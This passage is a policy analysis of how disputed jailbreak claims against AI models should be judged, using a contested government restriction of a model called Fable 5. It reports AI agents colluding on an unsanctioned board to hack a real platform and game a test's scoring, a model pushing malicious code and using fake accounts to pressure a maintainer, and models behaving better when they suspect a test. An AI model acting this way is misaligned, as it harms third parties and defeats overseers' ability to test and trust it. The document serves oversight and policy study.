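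There are serious doubts about that authority. Fable 5's users receive answers to their prompts but never obtain the model's weights or code. As Harvard Law Review explains, Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible because some answers might count as controlled technology. But a ban on all foreign access would then have to be justified as preventive, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and whether they could was the fact in dispute.

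No court decided the matter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on June 23 to cancel the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

European law sets clearer conditions. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Oddly, the article doesn't require such concern before the Commission asks a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", though EU law's general principle of proportionality should make the Commission justify a harsher step more fully.

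The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission act faster by keeping a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs a "prima facie finding" that the developer broke the AI Act, meaning evidence that would establish a breach if nothing contradicted it. It would have to connect a dangerous jailbreak to a failed duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the jailbreak would not be enough by itself.

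Outside experts can start the EU process with a formal alert, which *Article 90, EU AI Act* requires to include the relevant facts and the reasons for concern. Developers get more protection at later stages. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must let the company see the documents cited in the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond to those findings. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that extends the procedural rights in EU product law to AI developers. The procedural regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so it was not in force during the June dispute.

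State AI laws are poorly suited to urgent cases. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on published safety plans, incident reports and penalties, and neither has a procedure for withdrawing a model over a jailbreak. A state attorney general could instead ask a court for an order under general consumer law. In California, a judge considering a temporary order weighs the state's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, which is close to the threshold calculation.

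US product recall law is a useful comparison because it requires little evidence before a company must report a possible hazard and much more before the regulator can order a recall. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. Before ordering a recall, the regulator must also offer a hearing, though it can go straight to court if the danger is imminent. The analogy is imperfect because a jailbreak needs an attacker, whereas a faulty heater can burn down a house by itself. A developer can also patch a hosted model for everyone at once, which makes full withdrawal harder to justify than for a heater.

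| Route | What officials must show | Developer's chance to answer first | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | No published standard of proof | None required | Can rule on legal powers, but ordinary review does not apply |
| EU interim measure | Urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach | Limited when the matter is urgent | EU courts can review the decision |
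| EU request to reduce a risk | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Usually, and the Commission may open a dialogue | EU courts can review binding decisions |
| State consumer lawsuit | A likely violation that outweighs the harm of a temporary order | Normally, before the judge rules | A judge decides |
| US product recall, as an analogy | A defect that creates a substantial hazard | A hearing before a compulsory recall | Courts can review the order |

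### Matching the evidence to the action

None of these laws specifies what evidence of a jailbreak justifies each step. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. The Miami Herald reported that the White House and Anthropic were drafting their own framework within days of the shutdown. The ladder below is a proposal that combines the threshold calculation with Clymer and colleagues' preference for repairs before restrictions, and with the lower standard that European and recall law accept for urgent or preliminary steps. The time limits are suggestions.

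| Evidence | Action | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot or spoken claim | The developer preserves its logs and requests the full transcript. | The claimant provides nothing that anyone can check. |
| An independent tester repeats the bypass, but nobody knows how dangerous it is. | The developer patches it and monitors for its use, and testers try it on hard tasks within five days. | The tests show no advantage over tools that nobody can withdraw. |
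| Early tests find correct, harmful help that those tools cannot give, or the developer refuses to allow testing. | Officials block the affected uses. | After 14 days, unless further tests confirm the danger. |
| Blind tests confirm a large advantage, attackers could obtain the technique, and patches have failed. | Officials limit the model to vetted users. | A repair passes the same tests. |
| Tests confirm a large advantage, serious harm is under way or close, and narrower limits would not stop it. | Officials order full withdrawal and give written reasons. | After 30 days, unless officials renew it with current evidence. |

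The claimant has to provide evidence that others can check, and the developer has to allow the tests so that the developer cannot win the dispute by withholding evidence. Officials have the burden of proof for any lasting restriction. Once testers have measured what the jailbreak adds, a severity rating could summarize these categories.

Officials should be able to withdraw a model without waiting for a test if they have credible evidence that a jailbreak technique could cause mass casualties or cripple essential services before the test could finish. They should have to tell the developer what the technique is, and the withdrawal order should lapse after five days unless the first test results support it.

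Judging by the public evidence, Amazon's finding justified a patch and a five-day test on hard targets. If the government had stronger, unpublished evidence, this proposal would still have allowed it to act on June 12 under the emergency exception. It would then have had to show Anthropic that evidence and support the order with test results by June 17.

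## Who should decide a disputed claim?

In June 2026, no neutral party judged whether Fable 5 was dangerous. The Commerce Department weighed the evidence, imposed the restriction and decided when to lift it. Anthropic tested its own defence and chose the outside expert who reviewed Amazon's report.

Testers with access to the model should establish what the jailbreak lets an attacker do. But a public authority that is accountable for its choice should decide whether to restrict the model, because that decision depends partly on whose losses matter more.

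### What each side stands to gain

A competitor may win customers if a government restricts a rival's model. But Amazon is Anthropic's investor and reseller as well as its rival, so the shutdown probably cost Amazon money. That makes a purely commercial motive for its report less likely, though still possible.

A developer wants a low severity rating because a high one costs it sales. It may also prefer not to know about its model's risks. Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper cite a warning from legal scholars that a written record of those risks could later help people sue the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper once emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have feared lawsuits, or its safety team may have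 been understaffed.

Researchers gain much more attention, and sometimes more money or customers, from a dramatic finding than from reporting that a technique worked only twice and produced information found in textbooks. Government testers may face political pressure. If CAISI had concluded in mid-June that the bypass was harmless, it would have contradicted an order signed by the Secretary of its own department.

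An assessor can use these interests to decide what to check first, though none of them makes a claim false. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as Anthropic's admission that its new classifier blocks more harmless requests, carry extra weight.

### Comparing the candidates

Six criteria are useful for comparing possible decision-makers. A decision-maker needs access to the logs and to the model, both with and without its safeguards, and the technical skill to repeat a jailbreak and judge the output. It should be independent of the claimant and the developer, and able to store secret or hazardous material safely. It has to work fast, because attackers may find the technique within days. It should also be accountable, giving reasons for its decisions and answering to someone who can overrule them.

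The entries below are judgements, since most of these candidates have never decided a jailbreak dispute.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Sensitive material | Speed | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | High | None | Good, but usually no classified evidence | Hours | Shareholders and regulators |
| Bug bounty operator | Submissions, plus what the developer shares | Varies | Low if the developer pays | Confidentiality contracts | Days | Its clients |
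| Expert chosen by one party | What that party shows | High in one field | Doubtful | Varies | Days | Nobody formally |
| CAISI | By agreement | High | Low if its department is a party | Strong | Days to weeks | The Commerce Secretary and Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | By agreement | High | Fairly good in American disputes | Strong | Days to weeks | British ministers and Parliament |
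| EU AI Office | Legal powers | Can appoint experts | Good, but it also enforces the law | Legal duty of secrecy | Probably weeks or months | EU courts |
| Non-profit evaluator | By invitation | High | Moderate | Limited | Days to weeks | Nobody formally |
| Standing investigation board | Legal powers, if legislators grant them | Depends on hiring | High, if well designed | Could be strong | Months for a full inquiry | The legislature |
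| Courts | Can order disclosure | Rely on experts | High | Closed hearings | Usually months | Higher courts |

The developer can start work within the hour, so it should make the first assessment and supply the data for everyone else's assessments, but it should not make the final decision. A bug bounty operator is better at receiving reports than at judging disputes, and its bias depends on who pays it. A platform that works for developers has a reason to keep them happy, whereas 0DIN sells a jailbreak scanner and benefits when jailbreaks look common.

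An expert chosen by one party can still provide useful evidence. Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report, for example, came from Katie Moussouris. But readers can't tell whether a company would have publicised an unfavourable review. It would be better if each side named an expert and both experts saw the same material.

CAISI and AISI come closest to having both the skill and the access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both bodies versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, details of how the safeguards worked, and direct access to classifier scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards rather than patch the specific flaw. This is a developer's favorable account of its own partnership, but it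 shows that government testers have already had nearly everything they would need to calculate how much of a model's capability a jailbreak recovers.

AISI also measures the baseline. In July 2026 it reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Having a figure like that already published would make it harder for the parties to a dispute to choose a convenient comparison.

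Developers can refuse access to both bodies. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute in this way. The same month, OpenAI let the institute test its model before public release with the cybersecurity classifiers switched off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Because testing depends on the developer's consent, it is most likely to be blocked when the developer expects bad results.

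The EU's AI Office can investigate a claim without the developer's consent. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Office also enforces the Act, so a developer may treat its questions as the start of a prosecution and answer through lawyers. Its decisions also apply only in the EU.

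Courts are the most independent option but usually the slowest. The lawsuit over the Fable 5 order ended before any judge ruled. Courts are also better suited to reviewing whether officials acted lawfully than to finding out what a prompt does.

A standing board could combine legal powers with independence. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, while a separate agency regulates airlines. The board can compel evidence but cannot punish anyone. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff, who work under the board's direction. US law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, and a similar rule for AI could reduce the fear of liability that Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe. Air accident investigations often last a year or more, which would be too slow for a disputed jailbreak claim, so an AI board would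 need permanent staff who could begin testing on the day a claim arrived.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two investigations in 2026 show how outsiders can examine a company's model after something has gone wrong. In both cases, AI agents attacked real targets during a cybersecurity test although nobody had tried to trick them into it, so neither investigation began as a jailbreak claim.

The first concerned OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, many of which were impossible to solve in the permitted way. OpenAI ran its own investigation and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, brought in advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. It also let in two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an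 AI safety organisation.

On August 26, the three published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

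The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. It received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and the return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted gaps, the company supplied a broader set. The team then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and estimated from the results that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. An examiner in a jailbreak dispute could run a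 similar check when a developer says it has handed over every conversation that used the technique.

There was also a lot that the team could not check:

- It could not put questions to the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- It could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset.
- It had too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that same model. It made errors, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.
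- It had agreed to answer only seven questions. These left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

The last limit would matter most in a jailbreak dispute, where the main question is how well a safeguard works. OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity classifiers for the test. The team thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside its remit.

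OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The team stated that, apart from cases noted in the text, the company removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. It also disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting future investigators had affected its judgement as it drafted and edited the report. The team stands by its findings, and its openness about this pressure is a reason to trust them. But any examiner who needs the company's permission to investigate the next incident would face the same pressure.

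A jailbreak dispute would be easier to investigate in some ways, because it may involve only a few dozen conversations, which people can read for themselves, and the model usually still exists. But four weeks passed between METR's agreement with OpenAI and publication, which is longer than the entire Fable 5 shutdown of less than three weeks.

METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to review incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic says the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and that the two can extend it. Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with the reviewers. These terms are better than six days and seven questions, but Anthropic, as the company under review, still had to agree to them.

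### Two reports on one test of Mythos 5

The second precedent began on July 28, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been testing models on a standard hacking exercise, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models internet access and left some safety filters off. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

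AISI published its first findings a week later. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs and attributes 17 of those actions to Mythos 5. On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis of why the model had behaved this way. AISI (2026) states that Anthropic carried out its analysis independently.

The two accounts agree on the main facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43, which fits the institute's figures if those larger totals include other models. Both accounts describe the conduct as serious, and Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and the institute also both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

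The agreement between Anthropic and AISI is meaningful because their methods differed. Anthropic examined the worst transcript in depth and then the other eight. AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and varied it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

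The reports differ over why newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. AISI observed that the newer models attacked less but also remarked more often that they were in a test. Improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test might not. The training explanation is more favourable to Anthropic, which trained the models. Comparing attack rates in simulations that the models do and do not recognise as tests could help decide between the explanations, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

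AISI had its own interests to protect, because it had let a model reach the open internet. It might have preferred to focus on the model's character, and the developer might have preferred to focus on AISI's internet settings. But AISI told The Record that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and the developer also admitted something unflattering. These admissions make their shared account more credible than either report would have been alone.

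Paired reports would suit a jailbreak dispute well. If the developer and an outside examiner analyse the same logs separately and publish on the same day, readers can see which facts both accept and which conclusions depend on who wrote the report. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model mostly need a description of what happened. The institute took a week to produce that, and about twelve weeks to explain why it happened.

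### Reporting a jailbreak today

An examiner can't start work until somebody reports the jailbreak, and many researchers have no safe way to do that. Gleave and Barton-Cooper found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which have no space to explain a technique and no guarantee of a reply. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

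Researchers must apply to join the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company grades participants' work by criteria that they cannot see. Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Moussouris, who helped establish the older norms for reporting software flaws, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even those it has already fixed. The terms also leave unclear whether participants may warn other companies whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

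Some secrecy is justified, since a working jailbreak for weapons advice is dangerous until the developer fixes it. In cybersecurity, researchers traditionally kept their findings from the public for a few months but could still warn other affected companies privately. A permanent nondisclosure agreement is much stricter than safety requires, and it may fail to keep the findings secret if researchers who refuse to sign it post them on social media instead.

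Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the June dispute, has much better terms. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of risk.

Researchers also face legal uncertainty. Testing for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules, and companies' promises not to pursue good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. The EU's code of practice limits how long developers can make some independent evaluators wait to publish, but an unaffiliated person with an ordinary account gets no such protection.

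### Proposals for new institutions

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to immediately narrow their NDAs, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year, and begin sharing jailbreak data with one another regularly. If a company grades submissions itself, an independent expert should be able to hear appeals. The company could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would publish the number of overrides.

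In the longer term, they propose a third-party clearinghouse. It would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and disclose how long each company took to fix its models. The proposal is based on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. A group of academics has already released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it is at an early stage and relies on developers choosing to respond.

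The proposal would fix the reporting problem and much of the grading problem. It would be less useful in a dispute like the one in June, when the developer already had the report and the argument was about whether the government should act. A clearinghouse funded by developers would also need protection from their influence, such as fixed contributions that no company could withdraw after a bad rating.

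The US government's plans so far concentrate on testing before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework, required by the June 2 executive order, for measuring whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Such tests could establish in advance what a model can do without its safeguards, which testers would otherwise spend the first days of a dispute finding out. They would not show whether a particular jailbreak unlocks the capability. The same order provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse, but receiving and passing on reports is different from deciding whether a disputed report is correct.

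METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log cases in which their agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would ideally run those investigations, or at least review them. METR would be an obvious candidate for that work, so it may have an interest in the proposal. Companies could treat serious jailbreaks the same way.

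### A procedure that takes a week

Most parts of a workable procedure already exist, but they are in different places and usually rely on voluntary agreement. The deadlines below are suggestions, chosen to fit the five-day test proposed earlier.

| Step | Deadline | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Day 0 | Anthropic's cyber programme, CERT/CC and FLARE-AI | One channel for all developers and all kinds of harm |
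| Joint test plan | Day 2 | Negotiated terms, such as METR's with OpenAI | A rule for when the parties disagree |
| First results | Day 5 | Skilled testers at AISI, CAISI and non-profits | Guaranteed access to models and logs |
| Right to reply | Day 6 | EU procedure before fines, and company comments on METR's draft | Any such right before a US export control letter |
| Findings sent to officials | Day 7 | Informal advice from CAISI and others | A duty to consider them |
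| Published summary | Within 30 days | Reports by METR and AISI | A duty to publish |
| Appeal | Request within 14 days of the findings | Courts, on legal questions | A second technical opinion |

Every claimant, including a competitor or government agency, files the full transcript and the details needed to repeat the jailbreak, and declares any financial interest in the result. The receiving body sends the file to the developer and the relevant authorities the same day, and the developer preserves its logs. Only staff cleared to handle material about weapons have access to it. A researcher who files in good faith should not lose an account or be sued for the testing, and should be free to publish a general description once the developer has fixed the problem or an embargo of, say, 90 days has passed.

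By the second day, the developer and the claimant agree on the tasks, the baseline and the number of attempts. If they can't agree, the examiner decides. Neither side may exclude the two central questions, whether a safeguard failed and how much more help an attacker got from the model than from the alternatives. That rule would prevent the kind of gap OpenAI's terms left in METR's investigation.

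The best examiner available now is probably a joint team from AISI and CAISI, with a non-profit evaluator as an observer. The two institutes have already assessed the cybersecurity capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. When the US government is a party, as it was in June, AISI should lead, because CAISI would be checking the case of its own department, Commerce. American officials may object to giving a foreign institute a role in a national security matter, but the team would only report what the jailbreak does, and those officials would still make the decision. If their case rests on classified evidence that they cannot share with Britain, an American examiner outside the Commerce Department could review that part.

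The developer and the claimant then have a day to respond to a draft. They can correct errors and ask the examiner to remove hazardous details or trade secrets, but the examiner decides what to remove. Officials receive the findings with both replies attached. They apply the standard of proof for the step they are considering and give written reasons. In an emergency, they could act before receiving the findings.

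The published summary should give the model version, the number of attempts, the baseline, each assessor's scores and the examiner's opinion of the redactions. METR's (2025) review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI models is a useful example. METR saw evidence that the public did not, and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. Readers can't check such a judgment, but it is more reassuring than the developer's own word.

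An appeal on the facts would go to a second examiner, who would rerun only the disputed tests. An appeal against the restriction itself would go to a court. In the United States, Congress would first have to widen judges' powers, since ordinary judicial review does not cover export control decisions. Restrictions should expire on schedule even while an appeal is pending, because otherwise officials could keep a model offline for months by defending the case slowly.
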